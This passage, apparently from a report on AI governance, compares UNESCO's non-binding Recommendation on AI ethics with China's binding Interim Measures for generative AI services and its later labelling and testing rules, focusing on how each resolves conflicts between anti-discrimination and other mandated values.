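The Recommendation states that its values can conflict and calls for a judgment in each context, but any limit on human rights must have a legal basis and be necessary and proportionate. Under this approach, a developer could adapt a chatbot's examples, manners and language to a country, but majority support in a survey would not justify a hiring tool that favors men. The Recommendation is not binding, so its effect depends on how governments apply it. The United States announced in July 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end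 of 2026.

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, binding since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values". It also requires them to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, sex, age, occupation or health when they design algorithms, choose training data and run their services.

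This differs from value matching as researchers use the term, because the Communist Party defines the values and no survey can change them. The 12 official values include equality, as well as patriotism and harmony. A Chinese chatbot that advised employers to prefer men could therefore break both requirements, even if most Chinese people agreed with it. The two requirements can also conflict. A user from an ethnic minority who complains of discrimination by officials may need a frank answer, but the same article forbids content that harms national unity or the country's image.

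China has added to these rules since 2023. Providers have had to label AI-generated content since September 2025, and a national standard that took effect that November sets out how to test a service. It lists 31 kinds of risk and puts breaches of socialist values and discrimination in separate groups. A provider can test for each separately, but the standard gives no public body outside the state a role in deciding what to do when the two conflict.
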